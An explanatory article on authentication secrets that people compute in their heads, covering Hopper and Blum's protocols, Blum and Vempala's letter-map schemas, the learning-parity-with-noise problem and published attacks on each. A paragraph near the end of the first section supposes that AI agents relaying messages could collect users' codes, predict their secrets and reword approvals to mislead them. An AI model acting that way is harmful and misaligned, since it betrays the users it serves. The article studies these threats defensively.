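# Secrets People Compute in Their Heads, and Adversaries That Observe, Predict or Persuade Them

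## What a human-computable secret is and who attacks it

Authentication is how a person proves their identity to a computer. Most people use a password. Many now use a trusted device, such as a security key or a phone holding a passkey, which stores its own cryptographic key and computes for them. A person memorises a human-computable secret, as they would a password, but never types it. Instead of relying on a device, they use the secret to work out in their head the answer to a question from the computer.

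The subject grew out of a question in Matsumoto and Imai's *Human Identification Through Insecure Channel* (1991): how can a computer identify a person over a channel that other people can watch? Their examples included a user at an online terminal and a chip card that can reach its holder only through somebody else's equipment, such as a vending machine. Analysts later broke the paper's scheme, but the problem stayed open. Ten years later, Hopper and Blum's *Secure Human Identification Protocols* restated it for a traveller who has lost his luggage and has no card, phone or laptop that he trusts.

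### A toy example

Suppose a customer and a bank privately agree on three positions out of ten, say the second, fifth and ninth. These positions are the secret. When the customer wants to log in, the bank's computer (the verifier) shows ten random digits, called the challenge. The customer adds the digits at the three secret positions, keeps only the last digit of the sum (the sum modulo 10), and types it as the response. The rule that turns a secret and a challenge into a response is called the schema.

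| Round | Challenge | Digits at positions 2, 5 and 9 | Response | Secrets that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 7 1 0 8 3 9 2 6 5 | 7 + 8 + 6 = 21 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 0 5 9 2 8 1 7 4 6 | 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 1 8 0 5 2 7 3 9 4 | 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 | 5 | 1 |

A round is one challenge and its response. A stranger who types a random digit has a one in ten chance of passing a round, so the verifier asks for several. With six rounds, the stranger's chance of passing them all is one in a million. The rounds of a single login make up a session, and a transcript is a record of the challenges and responses.

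The last column shows how much an observer learns from a transcript. There are 120 ways to pick three positions out of ten, and anyone who copies down the table can try them all. Only 12 of them give the right response in round 1, and only the true secret gives the right response in all of the first three rounds. An observer can therefore find the secret halfway through a six-round login with this toy scheme. Serious proposals have many more possible secrets. Hopper and Blum consider 19 positions in a challenge of 1,000 digits, which allows about 7 × 10³⁹ secrets, and they also have the person give some wrong answers on purpose.

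A secret can also be a memorised mapping from pictures or letters to digits. In *Towards Human Computable Passwords* (Blocki, Blum and colleagues, 2014), the user memorises a random digit for each of a set of pictures. In one version, a challenge shows 14 pictures, numbered 0 to 13. The user adds the digits for pictures 10 and 11, modulo 10, and the result is the number of the picture to look up next. They add that picture's digit to the digits for pictures 12 and 13, and the last digit of the sum is the response. The user repeats these three additions on fresh challenges until the password is as long as they want. *Publishable Humanly Usable Secure Password Creation Schemas* (Blum and Vempala, 2015) uses a website's name as the challenge. Its simplest schema replaces each distinct letter of a name such as AMAZON with a memorised digit, and the digits are the password for that site.

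### Why a password fails and a public schema need not

An ordinary password amounts to a schema with one challenge, "what is your password?", and one response. Anyone who sees that response can reuse it. For this reason, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the 2025 guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not classify passwords as "replay-resistant". Encrypting the connection only partly helps, because an adversary can take the password before it enters the encrypted channel, for instance by looking over a shoulder or recording keystrokes. A printed list of one-time passwords resists replay, but the person has to carry it, and a thief can copy it.

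The customer's arithmetic can be public knowledge as long as the key stays secret. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces this convention to an 1883 article on military cryptography by the linguist August Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Any secret can leak, so a designer should keep as few as possible and make them easy to replace. If the bank's customers all use the same rule, the rule will get out, and teaching everybody a new one takes far more work than picking three new positions.

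The second reason, which matters more for schemas that people work in their heads, is that nobody can measure the strength of a vague method. Blum and Vempala cite the common advice to string together the first letters of the words in a sentence. The advice seldom says how to choose the sentence, so nobody can tell how many sentences an adversary would have to try. They therefore ask that a schema be precise enough for a computer to follow, and "publishable", meaning that the adversary knows everything except the user's random choices. The count of 120 for the toy is already based on an adversary who knows that much.

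### Security after *k* sessions

Hopper and Blum turned "safe while someone watches" into a definition with numbers in it. Write H for the person's side of the protocol, C for the verifier's side and z for the secret they share. ⟨H(z), C(z)⟩ is the outcome of a session between them, and T(H(z), C(z)) is its transcript. A protocol is (p, k)-secure against passive adversaries if every computationally bounded adversary A satisfies

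Pr[⟨A(Tᵏ(H(z), C(z))), C(z)⟩ = accept] ≤ p.

This means that A first receives the transcripts of k independent sessions, then takes the person's place in front of C, and C lets A in with probability at most p. "Computationally bounded" means that A has large but limited computing power. *The Complexity of Human Computation* (Blum and Vempala, 2017) sets the limit for some of its tasks at 10²⁴ steps, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of early 2017 about four months.

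The six-round toy scheme has a p of one in a million when k is 0 and close to 1 as soon as k is 1, so by this measure it is no better than a password. A useful scheme keeps p low for a large k. Hopper and Blum consider a million sessions large enough, since a person logging in a hundred times a day would need 27 years to produce them. They note that a p of about one in 10,000 is enough for cash machines.

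A passive adversary only listens, while an active one can also change the messages between H and C during the k sessions. A protocol is (p, k)-secure against active adversaries if A's chance of getting in afterwards is still below p. This is much harder to achieve. Against the toy protocol, an active adversary could send a challenge, then send it again with one digit altered. If the response changes, that position belongs to the secret. Hopper and Blum knew of no solution that met the active definition for more than one session, so they added a weaker goal in which the person may refuse to go on. A protocol is (p, q, k)-detecting if an adversary that has listened to k sessions has a chance below p of fooling the verifier, and a chance below q of posing as the verifier without the person noticing. Once the person notices, they stop answering until they and the verifier have exchanged a new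 secret.

These protocols are useful only if people can carry them out. A protocol is (α, β, t)-human executable if at least a fraction 1 − α of the population can carry out H's part unaided and without error, in at most t seconds, with probability greater than 1 − β. Hopper and Blum's long-term goal was (0.1, 0.1, 10), meaning that at least nine people in ten would succeed more than nine times in ten, within ten seconds. They rated their own protocols at roughly (0.9, 0.2, 300), meaning that about one person in ten could carry them out, taking up to five minutes, and called that impractical. Executability conflicts with the security definitions because longer challenges and extra rounds lower p but raise t. The last of Kerckhoffs's six rules addressed the same difficulty by requiring that a system need neither mental strain nor a long list of rules to remember.

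### Guessing, online and offline

An adversary that has seen no sessions can still try to guess the secret. Cryptographers measure how hard this is in bits of entropy. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and a secret drawn at random from N equally likely possibilities has log₂ N bits. The toy secret has 6.9 bits, a random six-digit PIN has 19.9, and a secret that assigns a random digit to each of the 26 letters has about 86. In general, if the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

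The formula is a poor guide to secrets that people choose for themselves. Suppose half of a site's users have the same password and each of the others has a random 128-bit string. That distribution has 65 bits of entropy, which sounds strong, but a single guess opens half the accounts. Bonneau explains in *The science of guessing* (2012) that entropy reflects the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find a secret when each question can be about any group of candidates, whereas an attacker at a login page can test only one candidate at a time. The average number of guesses per password is misleading too. Among 32 million passwords leaked from the gaming site RockYou, about two dozen looked like random 128-bit strings, and those few pushed the average above 2¹⁰⁶.

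A more informative measure is the probability of success for an attacker who tries passwords from most to least popular. The probability of guessing an account's password within β guesses is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th most popular password. The min-entropy, −log₂ p₁, depends only on the first guess and is one bit for the imaginary site.

How large β can get depends on where the guessing happens. In online guessing, the attacker submits each guess to the real verifier, which can count failures. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures before the verifier must disable the password. In offline guessing, the attacker has stolen the verifier's file of hashed passwords (a hash is a scrambled form that is easy to compute and hard to reverse) and tests guesses on their own machines, where no one counts failures. *Pushing on String* (Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot,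 2016) gives coarse thresholds. A password that withstands 10⁶ guesses (about 20 bits) is safe online, and one that cannot withstand 10¹⁴ (about 47 bits) will be guessed in a serious offline attack. Extra strength between those figures makes no difference to either attack.

Anyone who has watched one login with a human-computable secret can guess offline instead of online. Like a stolen hash file, the transcript lets them test candidate secrets in private and without limit, as in the last column of the table. Stealing the verifier's records can make even this guessing unnecessary, since in Hopper and Blum's setting C holds z itself.

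### Three adversaries

The definitions depend on assumptions about what the adversary has seen, where the secret came from and how the person behaves. A different kind of adversary attacks each assumption.

The observing adversary, which Hopper and Blum call passive, collects transcripts and computes on them without interfering. It attacks the assumption that it has too few transcripts to break the scheme. A scheme that is secure after ten observed sessions may be insecure after a thousand, so any claim that a secret resists observation must state k, the number of sessions observed.

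A predicting adversary may not need transcripts. It uses knowledge of people in general, or of one person, to guess what that person chose or will answer, and so it attacks the assumption that the secret is random. The proofs rely on this assumption. Blocki and colleagues draw the mapping uniformly at random, and Blum and Vempala have the user roll a ten-sided die 26 times, but people seldom randomize their choices on their own. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* gives the example of someone who would have chosen "password" and who, when a site demands a capital letter and a number, is fairly likely to settle on "Password1". For a particular user, *MoPE* (2025), a paper on password guessing, describes models that infer one password from another that has already leaked. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) suggests that language models could gather details about a victim and then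 rank the passwords that person is most likely to have. If a schema asks for deliberate mistakes, this adversary can also try to predict when the person will make them, since the person has to choose those moments at random.

The persuading adversary communicates with the person to obtain the secret, a response or an approval (the person's recorded consent to one specific action that a machine has proposed). It attacks the assumption that the user is unwilling to help the adversary. The formulas treat H as a fixed program that only answers challenges, but a real person can read the secret out over the telephone. NIST observes that phishing and social engineering work as well on long, complex passwords as on simple ones. Mental arithmetic offers no obvious protection against a relay either, in which the adversary passes a genuine challenge to the real person and the person's response back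 to the verifier. NIST does not classify any method as phishing-resistant if the person types in the output by hand, since nothing ties the typed digits to one connection. Even Hopper and Blum's active definition does not cover relays. Its adversary may tamper with earlier sessions but must face the verifier alone at the end, whereas in a relay the person is still giving correct answers.

An AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks for somebody, could occupy all three positions if it carried messages between a person and a verifier. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists one-time passwords from email among the credentials that agents already handle, so an agent can be well placed to collect transcripts. Access to the person's messages and files would also give it material for prediction. It may also write the text that the person reads to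 learn what they are approving. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) describes agents that can rewrite what a user supplies before it reaches a service, though it focuses on malicious users, not malicious agents.

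## Proofs that count how many responses expose the secret

Three responses were enough to identify the true secret among the 120 candidates in the toy scheme. A similar count works for any scheme in which the secret determines the response. It assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power, which can test every candidate secret against everything it has observed. A more complicated schema gives extra protection against such an adversary only if it reduces what each response reveals.

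### The counting bound

If a secret holds H bits and each response reveals at most b bits, fewer than H/b responses carry too little information to determine the secret. If each response reveals close to b bits, about H/b responses will determine it.

Suppose a person memorises 100 random digits, one for each of 100 pictures, and answers each challenge with a single digit. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible secrets, so H = log₂ 10¹⁰⁰ ≈ 332 bits. Each response reveals at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so an adversary needs at least 332/3.32 = 100 responses to identify the secret. Counting the wrong secrets that remain gives about the same number. Each has about a one in ten chance of producing the right digit, so roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁻ᵐ still fit after m responses. That is ten billion after 90 responses and about one after 100. After 103, the chance that any remain is about one in a thousand. Blocki and colleagues,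 whose picture scheme has this form, acknowledge that an adversary with unlimited computing power could break it with a number of responses proportional to the number of pictures.

In some schemes, a response reveals less about the secret than the number of possible responses suggests. *BehavioCog* (Chauhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a phone login in which the user memorises 14 emojis out of 180. A challenge shows 30 emojis, each with a number from 0 to 4, and the user adds the numbers beside their own emojis, modulo 5. If none of their emojis appears, they answer at random. They write the response by hand, and the phone also checks the handwriting. The secret has about 68 bits, and a choice among five responses could reveal up to 2.32. But a candidate set with no emoji on the screen fits any response, so a wrong candidate fits a given response about 26% of the time instead of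 20%. Each response therefore reveals about 1.97 bits, and about 35 responses leave a single candidate. At two rounds per login, that takes 17 or 18 logins.

A designer might hope to make a secret last longer by asking for less revealing responses, such as yes or no. The 100 digits would then last for at least 332 responses instead of 100. But a stranger guesses a yes-or-no answer half the time, so the verifier needs 20 rounds, instead of six, to bring the chance of a lucky login down to one in a million. Either way the secret is good for about 16 logins. In general, a login that a stranger passes with probability p must reveal at least log₂(1/p) bits, so the number of logins a secret can survive is at most

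H / log₂(1/p).

Deliberate mistakes in the responses, as in Hopper and Blum's protocols, make little difference. Each response reveals less, but the verifier has to ask for more of them.

By this formula, Hopper and Blum's goal of a million sessions is far out of reach against an unlimited adversary. Even with a p of one in 10,000, a person would have to memorise about 13 million bits, or four million random digits. Blum and Vempala (2020), in *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model*, mention a champion memoriser, Akira Haraguchi, who took 10 to 15 years to learn 100,000 digits of π.

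Coskun and Herley (2008), in *Can “Something You Know” be Saved?*, concluded that a shared secret alone could not protect a login on a computer with spyware. They list three ways to keep an observer from seeing enough logins to determine the secret: a larger secret, more bits of the secret in each bit of the response, or a limit on the number of logins observed. The first two soon become too much work. In their example, a person uses every bit of a 60-bit secret in every bit of a 20-bit login. That takes 1,200 yes-or-no decisions, or two per second for ten minutes. By the counting bound, three such logins could still determine the secret.

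### A model of a person doing sums

If the secret has to stay small, the next question is how much protection a person can get for reasonable effort. Blum and Vempala measure effort by treating the person as a small computer with two memories. Long-term memory is large, slow to write and quick to read, and it retains what the person rehearses at intervals that keep doubling. Short-term memory is fast but holds only two or three "chunks", each a pointer to something such as a digit, a letter or a place in a word. When reading the challenge, the person can move one letter to the right or jump back to the start, but cannot step backwards.

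Each basic step counts as one unit, including moving to the next letter, looking up a memorised digit and comparing two digits. Addition counts as one unit for every digit it produces, so 4 + 3 counts as one and 4 + 9 as two, even if the person then keeps only the 3. An addition modulo 10 averages 1.5 units. The model also allows at most ten minutes to learn the schema, two hours to memorise the secret (including all rehearsals over a lifetime) and one minute to compute a password.

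Computer scientists usually ask how the number of steps grows as the input gets longer, and treat exponential growth as far worse than linear. Blum and Vempala count exact steps instead, because nobody will apply a mental schema to a very long input. When an input has x characters, the exponential 10^(x/10) is smaller than the linear 10(x + 10) for x up to 25. Blum and Vempala's basic security measure puts no limit on the adversary's steps.

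### Letter substitution and Skip to My Lou

The simplest schema in the 2020 paper is the letter substitution shown earlier for AMAZON, except that the user keeps repeated letters. Blum and Vempala illustrate it with a map that nobody should use, in which each letter stands for the last digit of its position in the alphabet. GMAIL becomes 73192 and APPLE becomes 16625. For each letter, the person looks up a digit, types it and moves on, so a name of n letters takes 3n steps. They estimate that memorising a random map takes half an hour of concentrated effort and about another half hour of rehearsals, and they cite a user study of related schemas.

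Letter substitution exposes part of the memorised letter-to-digit map every time someone sees a password. Anyone who sees 73192 next to GMAIL learns the digits for G, M, A, I and L. Skip to My Lou uses the same map but hides some of the working. The person starts a running total, modulo 10, at the digit for the last letter of the name. They then go through the name from the first letter to the last, add each letter's digit to the total, and type the new total only if it is below 5.

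With the same map, the starting total for GMAIL is 2, the digit for L:

| Letter | Its digit | New total (modulo 10) | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 7 | 2 + 7 = 9 | nothing |
| M | 3 | 9 + 3 = 12, so 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| I | 9 | 3 + 9 = 12, so 2 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |

The password is 2324. Setting up the total takes three steps. Each letter then takes five: one for the lookup, 1.5 for the addition, one for the comparison with 5, half a step for typing (since the person types only about half the totals) and one for moving on. A name of n letters therefore takes 5n + 3 steps, or 28 for GMAIL. Blum and Vempala consider a third of a second to one second per step typical, so GMAIL takes between 9 and 28 seconds. In their 2017 preprint, they gave the number of steps as 5n − 2 because they counted one letter too few.

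On average, the password is only about half as long as the name. A user who needs a longer one can add a fixed string to the name before starting. Adding the string to the finished password would be much less safe, since anyone who saw two passwords would recognise the part they had in common.

### How many passwords an adversary needs

Blum and Vempala's security number, Q, describes how many passwords an adversary has to see before it can work out another. A schema has security Q if an adversary that has seen the responses to fewer than Q random challenges has less than a one in ten chance of guessing the response to the next. They estimated Q for three sources of challenges, with 100,000 trials for each:

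| Source of challenges | Average Q | Standard deviation | Value reached in at least 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 6.23 | 1.80 | 4 |
| Top 500 internet domains | 6.60 | 2.03 | 4 |
| Random seven-letter strings | 7.54 | 1.58 | 6 |

The trials count challenges until one contains only letters that appeared in earlier challenges. With letter substitution, the adversary can then read off the password. Until then, every challenge has at least one new letter. Its digit is equally likely to be any of the ten, so a guess at the whole password succeeds at most one time in ten. For schemas that hide more than letter substitution does, Blum and Vempala treat the figures as lower bounds, because an adversary may have seen a letter many times without knowing its digit.

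Longer challenges do not always help. In the same trials, the average was 7.09 for single letters, peaked at 9.12 for strings of three letters and fell to 6.91 for strings of ten. A longer challenge has more letters that the adversary must already have seen, but each password the adversary sees also covers more letters.

Blum and Vempala compare these small numbers with the result for a person who has ten passwords and assigns them to websites at random. An adversary that sees that person's passwords one site at a time can expect a repeat in fewer than four attempts. Spending an hour memorising a letter map therefore raises the number from a little under four to between six and eight.

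A more complicated schema may not raise Q further. Rosenfeld's *Human-Usable Password Schemas* (2016) studied one in which the user adds each letter's digit to the previous digit of the password, then replaces the result using a second secret, a random rearrangement of the ten digits. There are 10²⁶ × 9! possible secrets. Each observed password should eliminate at least nine-tenths of the secrets that still fit, so Q can be at most about log₁₀(10²⁶ × 9!) ≈ 31.6. Blum and Vempala's simulation of an unlimited adversary gave a much lower figure, 6.91, because a ten-letter name produces ten digits at once and the adversary needs only the part of the secret that the next name uses.

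Rosenfeld then ran a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of equations, on an ordinary computer. The solver needed 6.89 passwords on average over several hundred thousand games, and no game took more than about a second. For this schema, it did as well as the unlimited adversary in the proofs.

Skip to My Lou slowed the computer down more. An observer cannot tell which totals the user left out, so each password fits many different sets of equations. For a ten-letter name there are 180 on average, and for a 20-letter name about 131,000. Rosenfeld tested a slightly different version, in which the user types totals of 5 or more, on random strings:

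| Length of challenge | Letters-seen estimate (Blum and Vempala) | Passwords needed in practice (Rosenfeld) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.12 | 8.45 |
| 4 | 8.82 | 9.53 |
| 5 | 8.39 | 9.46 |
| 10 | 6.91 | 7.87 |

Without totals, the adversary needed about one more password for strings of four letters or more. For strings of three letters, it needed fewer passwords than the supposed lower bound. This may be partly because Rosenfeld's adversary had ten guesses at each challenge. The bound is also not quite right for this schema, because an unseen letter near the end of a name may add nothing to the password. An adversary that assumes this can be right more than one time in ten.

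The longest game with ten-letter strings took about five minutes. With 15 letters, Rosenfeld's solver could not finish many of the games even after several days, though the passwords might still have contained enough information to determine the next one.

### A one-way function and a generator without proofs

Blum and Vempala try to use this difficulty to build a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A person must be able to compute this function mentally, and a computer must be unable to reverse it within 10²⁴ steps, except for a small fraction of outputs. Their candidate is Skip to My Lou with the roles of challenge and map exchanged. Everyone knows one long, random challenge C, and the input is the secret map x. The output y is what the person types after applying x to C. The adversary sees y and has to find a map that produces it from C.

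C needs roughly N ln N characters for an alphabet of N characters, so that every character is likely to appear. For 26 letters this is about 85 characters, which by the 5n + 3 formula means about 430 steps, or at least two minutes of mental arithmetic. A ten-character alphabet would be easier but useless, since an adversary could try all 10¹⁰ maps. Blum and Vempala know of no efficient way to reverse the function, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because few people had tried to find one. In the 2017 preprint they wrote that they had considered only two variants of Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, and had not managed to connect the problem to any known hard problem in machine learning.

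Blum and Vempala's second candidate is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that looks random. The user memorises a digit for each of the digits 0 to 9 and applies a variant of Skip to My Lou to the seed. The user then applies it to every second digit of the seed, to alternate pairs of digits, and so on, and joins the results. It is easy to lose one's place, so Blum and Vempala suggest counting on one's fingers. The generator is meant to double the length of a seed of 20 or more digits so that a computer limited to 10¹² steps cannot tell the output from random digits.

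They admit that they have no proof of this, "not even one based on reasonable assumptions", but "only a hope". They also show how to break the generator when the seed has ten digits. The 20 digits of output come from about 40 running totals, so there are at most 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², ways to choose which totals the user wrote down. Each choice gives a set of linear equations that a computer can solve in about 10⁴ steps. Trying them all takes about 10¹⁶ steps, or 28 hours on a laptop. A 20-digit seed would allow up to 2⁸⁰ choices, far too many for this method, but a faster one may exist.

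### Chosen challenges, patterned secrets and hundreds of logins

Q applies to random challenges. An adversary that chooses the challenges can learn the secret from far fewer responses. One challenge containing all 26 letters would expose the entire map used in letter substitution. The schema with the second secret has a similar weakness. After Blum presented it in a lecture, a reader of the Heidelberg Laureate Forum blog post *Mental cryptography and good passwords* worked out the secret rearrangement from the passwords for BRAIN, TRAIN, GRAIN and DRAIN. The blog's author replied that Blum had named chosen challenges as a drawback of the method, but thought it far-fetched that someone would lose four passwords for such similar names.

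Some counting proofs let the adversary choose which accounts to break into. In Shared Cues, a scheme from *Naturally Rehearsing Passwords* (2013), the user memorises short random stories about a person, an action and an object, and builds each password from several of them. In one version, each of 90 passwords uses four of 43 stories, and no two passwords share more than one story. An adversary that steals one password therefore lacks at least three of the four stories behind any other. After two thefts it lacks at least two, and after three at least one, but after four it may know them all. *Spaced Repetition and Mnemonics Enable Recall of Multiple Strong Passwords* (2014) treats two missing stories as enough to resist offline guessing and one as enough to resist online guessing.

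Every count also assumes that the secret is random. Another reader of the Heidelberg blog suggested that, instead of memorising a random map, the user could multiply each letter's position in the alphabet by a fixed number, modulo 9. The reader listed five suitable multipliers, and a reply pointed out that choosing among them gives less than three bits of secret, compared with 86 for a random map. Blum and Vempala's own schemas have a milder version of the problem. In one, the user memorises three ordinary words that together contain most of the alphabet. This takes about a minute, but an adversary can guess at the words, and Blum and Vempala put the schema's Q at only 3 to 4.

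Even with a random secret and random challenges, the guarantees do not extend to hundreds of logins. If a verifier sent a new challenge each time, a person who logged in once a day would use up a Q of 7 in a week. If the challenges are website names, Q counts sites instead of logins, because each site's password stays the same. An adversary who sees the Gmail password a second time learns nothing new, but seeing it once is enough to get into the account until the user changes the password.

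Blum and Vempala estimate that a user who memorises m separate maps, and picks one according to the challenge, gets nearly m times the Q of a single map. To withstand 100 observed passwords, a user would need about 15 maps, each taking around an hour to memorise, but the model allows only two hours in total. Schemes meant to last longer with a secret of manageable size have to rely on limits to the adversary's computing power.

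## Proofs that rest on hard computational problems

By the counting bound, about 40 correct responses contain enough information to identify 19 secret positions in a challenge of 1,000 digits. But a machine that tested 10²⁴ of the 7 × 10³⁹ candidates every second would need more than 200 million years to test them all. A scheme can therefore remain secure beyond the counting bound, provided that no much faster method of finding the positions exists.

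Nobody knows how to prove outright, for any of the schemes below, that an observer cannot log in. Hopper and Blum, and later Blocki and colleagues, proved it on the assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard. The case for each scheme's security therefore depends on the evidence that the problem is hard, and on whether that evidence applies to secrets small enough to memorise.

### Why error-free parity answers fail

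The simplest version uses bits. The secret is a string of n bits, x₁ to xₙ, and each challenge is another string of n bits. The person adds the secret bits at the positions where the challenge has a 1, and answers 0 if the sum is even or 1 if it is odd. This answer is called a parity. Suppose n is 4 and an observer sees the answers to the challenges 1100, 0110, 0111 and 1001:

x₁ + x₂ = 1
x₂ + x₃ = 1
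x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 0
x₁ + x₄ = 0

All sums are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. Adding the second and third equations cancels x₂ and x₃ and leaves x₄ = 1. The fourth equation then gives x₁ = 1, the first gives x₂ = 0 and the second gives x₃ = 1.

This method, Gaussian elimination, needs about n responses and roughly n³ steps, so a laptop can find a secret of 1,000 bits in seconds. It also works on the toy scheme with three secret positions, if the observer treats each position as an unknown that is 1 if the position is secret and 0 otherwise. For a challenge of 1,000 digits, elimination needs about 1,000 responses, or 167 logins of six rounds, instead of the 40 responses that the counting bound requires, but the computation is then trivial.

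### Learning parity with noise

Hopper and Blum's remedy is for the person to answer wrongly on purpose with some probability η, below one half. Elimination works by adding equations together, and the errors accumulate as it does so. The sum of s equations is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

If the error rate η is one in seven, a single equation is correct 86% of the time, the sum of two 76%, the sum of ten 52% and the sum of twenty 50.06%, barely better than guessing. The chance that 1,000 given equations contain no errors is about 10⁻⁶⁷, so the adversary cannot rely on getting error-free equations either.

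Recovering the secret from such answers is the problem of learning parity with noise, or LPN. The best method Hopper and Blum knew for the general problem was by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman. It still adds equations, but as few as it can. As *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains, the algorithm searches a huge collection of challenges for small groups whose sum leaves a single secret bit. Each group gives weak evidence about that bit, and many groups together determine it. The algorithm needs about 2^(n/log n) responses and a similar amount of time. For 1,000 bits, ignoring constants, that is around 2¹⁰⁰ responses, far more than any person will ever give.

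Hopper and Blum conjectured that no algorithm solves random instances of LPN in time polynomial in n and 1/(½ − η). As evidence, they cited Håstad's proof that even finding a secret that fits more than half of the responses is NP-hard. Some instances are therefore hard unless P = NP, but those that arise from random challenges could still be easy. They also cited Kearns's proof that a broad class of efficient algorithms, those that use only statistical averages, cannot learn parities from random challenges. Finally, they showed how to turn any instance into a random member of a family of about 2^(n²) instances, so that either the whole family is easy or only a negligible fraction of it is.

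They gave a second reduction, which makes the challenges themselves random by adding many of them together. Adding that many equations pushes the noise extremely close to one half, so the reduction applies only to algorithms that stay fast at such noise levels. The conjecture also covers slower algorithms, so the reduction supports it less than it seems to.

### Protocol 1

In Protocol 1, the verifier sends m random challenges, one at a time. The person answers each correctly with probability 1 − η. The verifier accepts the person if at least (1 − η)m answers are correct.

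The security proof is short. A passive observer sees random challenges and noisy answers, which are exactly the input to an LPN problem. Hopper and Blum cite an earlier result showing that the observer cannot imitate the person without also being able to recover the secret, because anyone who can predict the next answer noticeably better than a coin toss can use that ability to recover it.

A stranger can still get in by guessing, and Hopper and Blum's simplified formula, e^(−2m/3), underestimates that risk. With seven yes-or-no rounds and one error allowed, a guesser has an 8 in 128 chance of passing, or about 6%, while the formula gives 0.9%.

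For people, Hopper and Blum replaced the bits with decimal digits and used only k secret positions, as in the toy scheme. When an error is due, the person types a random digit. In a trial they used seven rounds with an error rate of one in seven, so the verifier required six correct answers. A stranger would pass about once in 156,000 attempts. But a person who made no accidental mistakes, and who decided at random in each round whether to make a deliberate error, would fail about 22% of the time, because the pass mark equals the average number of correct answers. Their definition of an identification protocol requires the verifier to accept the right person more than 90% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to five would let that person in 95% of the time and a stranger about once in 5,700 attempts.

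The decimal version also changes the problem on which security rests. The general evidence for LPN concerns secrets that can be any string of n bits, whereas a person memorises a few positions in a long challenge. Hopper and Blum based their security estimate for this related problem on the best attack they knew, meet-in-the-middle. The adversary computes the sums for every set of half as many positions as the secret contains, then looks for two sets whose sums add up to the observed responses most of the time. For 19 positions out of 1,000, there are about 2⁷⁸ half-sized sets, or 2.6 × 10²³, which they judged ample in 2001. This is about a quarter of the 10²⁴ steps that Blum and Vempala later took as an adversary's limit, although testing a set takes more than one step and storing the list would take an enormous amount of memory. *A New Human Identification Protocol and Coppersmith's Baby-Step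 Giant-Step Algorithm* (Asghar, Pieprzyk and Wang, 2010) describes another generic attack that further lowers the security of some of the best candidate protocols.

A cleverer rule for combining the digits would not help much. Hopper and Blum modelled the person as a machine that reads k secret positions in turn, holds one of Q possible values in mind and finally gives one of d possible responses. Meet-in-the-middle breaks any such scheme in about

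n^(k(1 − log d / (2 log Q)))

steps. When Q and d are both 10, this is n^(k/2). A person who kept a two-digit total in mind but typed only one digit would raise it to n^(3k/4), at the cost of harder sums.

An active adversary defeats Protocol 1 easily. It sends the same challenge several times and takes the most common answer as the true one. Doing this for n different challenges gives it n equations without errors, which it solves for the secret by Gaussian elimination.

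### Sum of k mins

Hopper and Blum's second problem does without deliberate errors. The secret is a set of k pairs of positions. The person takes the smaller digit from each pair and adds these digits modulo 10. Suppose the secret pairs are positions 2 and 5, and positions 3 and 9. In the challenge 4 7 1 0 8 3 9 2 6 5, the smaller of 7 and 8 is 7, the smaller of 1 and 6 is 1, and the response is 8.

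Elimination still works, but it needs one unknown for every pair of positions. For a challenge of n digits, it therefore needs about n(n − 1)/2 responses, which is 404,550 when n is 900.

A statistical attack might need fewer. The smaller of two random digits is 0 in 19% of cases and 9 in only 1%, so the responses are not quite uniform. An adversary can guess some of the secret positions, treat the rest as random and check whether the responses show the expected bias. The bias fades as the number of minimums grows. Hopper and Blum calculated how many responses an adversary needs to tell a sum of k minimums from random digits:

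| k | Responses needed | k | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4,154 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 12,848 |
| 3 | 44 | 9 | 39,696 |
| 4 | 140 | 10 | 122,682 |
| 5 | 532 | 11 | 379,100 |
| 6 | 1,346 | 12 | 1,171,498 |

Each of these figures is the reciprocal of the statistical distance between the two distributions, and telling apart two distributions this close usually takes many more samples than the figure given. For a 900-digit challenge, 12 is the smallest k at which the table's figure exceeds the 404,550 responses that elimination needs. A small k is also dangerous because, as Blocki and colleagues point out, an adversary can list every possible set of pairs and cross out those that do not fit.

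### Detecting a forged challenge

Without the errors, an adversary gains nothing by repeating a challenge, but can still expose the toy secret by making one-digit changes. Protocol 2 tries to prevent the one-digit attack in two ways.

The first is to give the challenge a pattern. The challenge consists of squares of 10 by 10 digits. For each square, the computer picks three random digits a, b and c, and the digit in column x and row y, both counted from 0, is ax + by + c modulo 10. With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 4, the top row is 4 7 0 3 6 9 2 5 8 1, and each digit below is one higher, modulo 10, than the digit above it. The person spot-checks the pattern. They also work out the digit at a secret position from three others instead of reading it directly. In the top row, for instance, the third digit is the sixth minus the fourth plus the first, and 9 − 3 + 4 = 10, which gives 0. An isolated change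 to the challenge is then unlikely to affect the response.

The second is a password for the challenge itself. The person and the verifier share two sets of pairs and a secret digit d. The computer generates challenges until it finds one whose sum of minimums for the first set equals d. The person checks this sum, and if it equals d, they respond with the sum for the second set. An adversary who invents a new challenge without knowing the first set has a one in ten chance of passing the check. If any check fails, the person stops and reports an intrusion.

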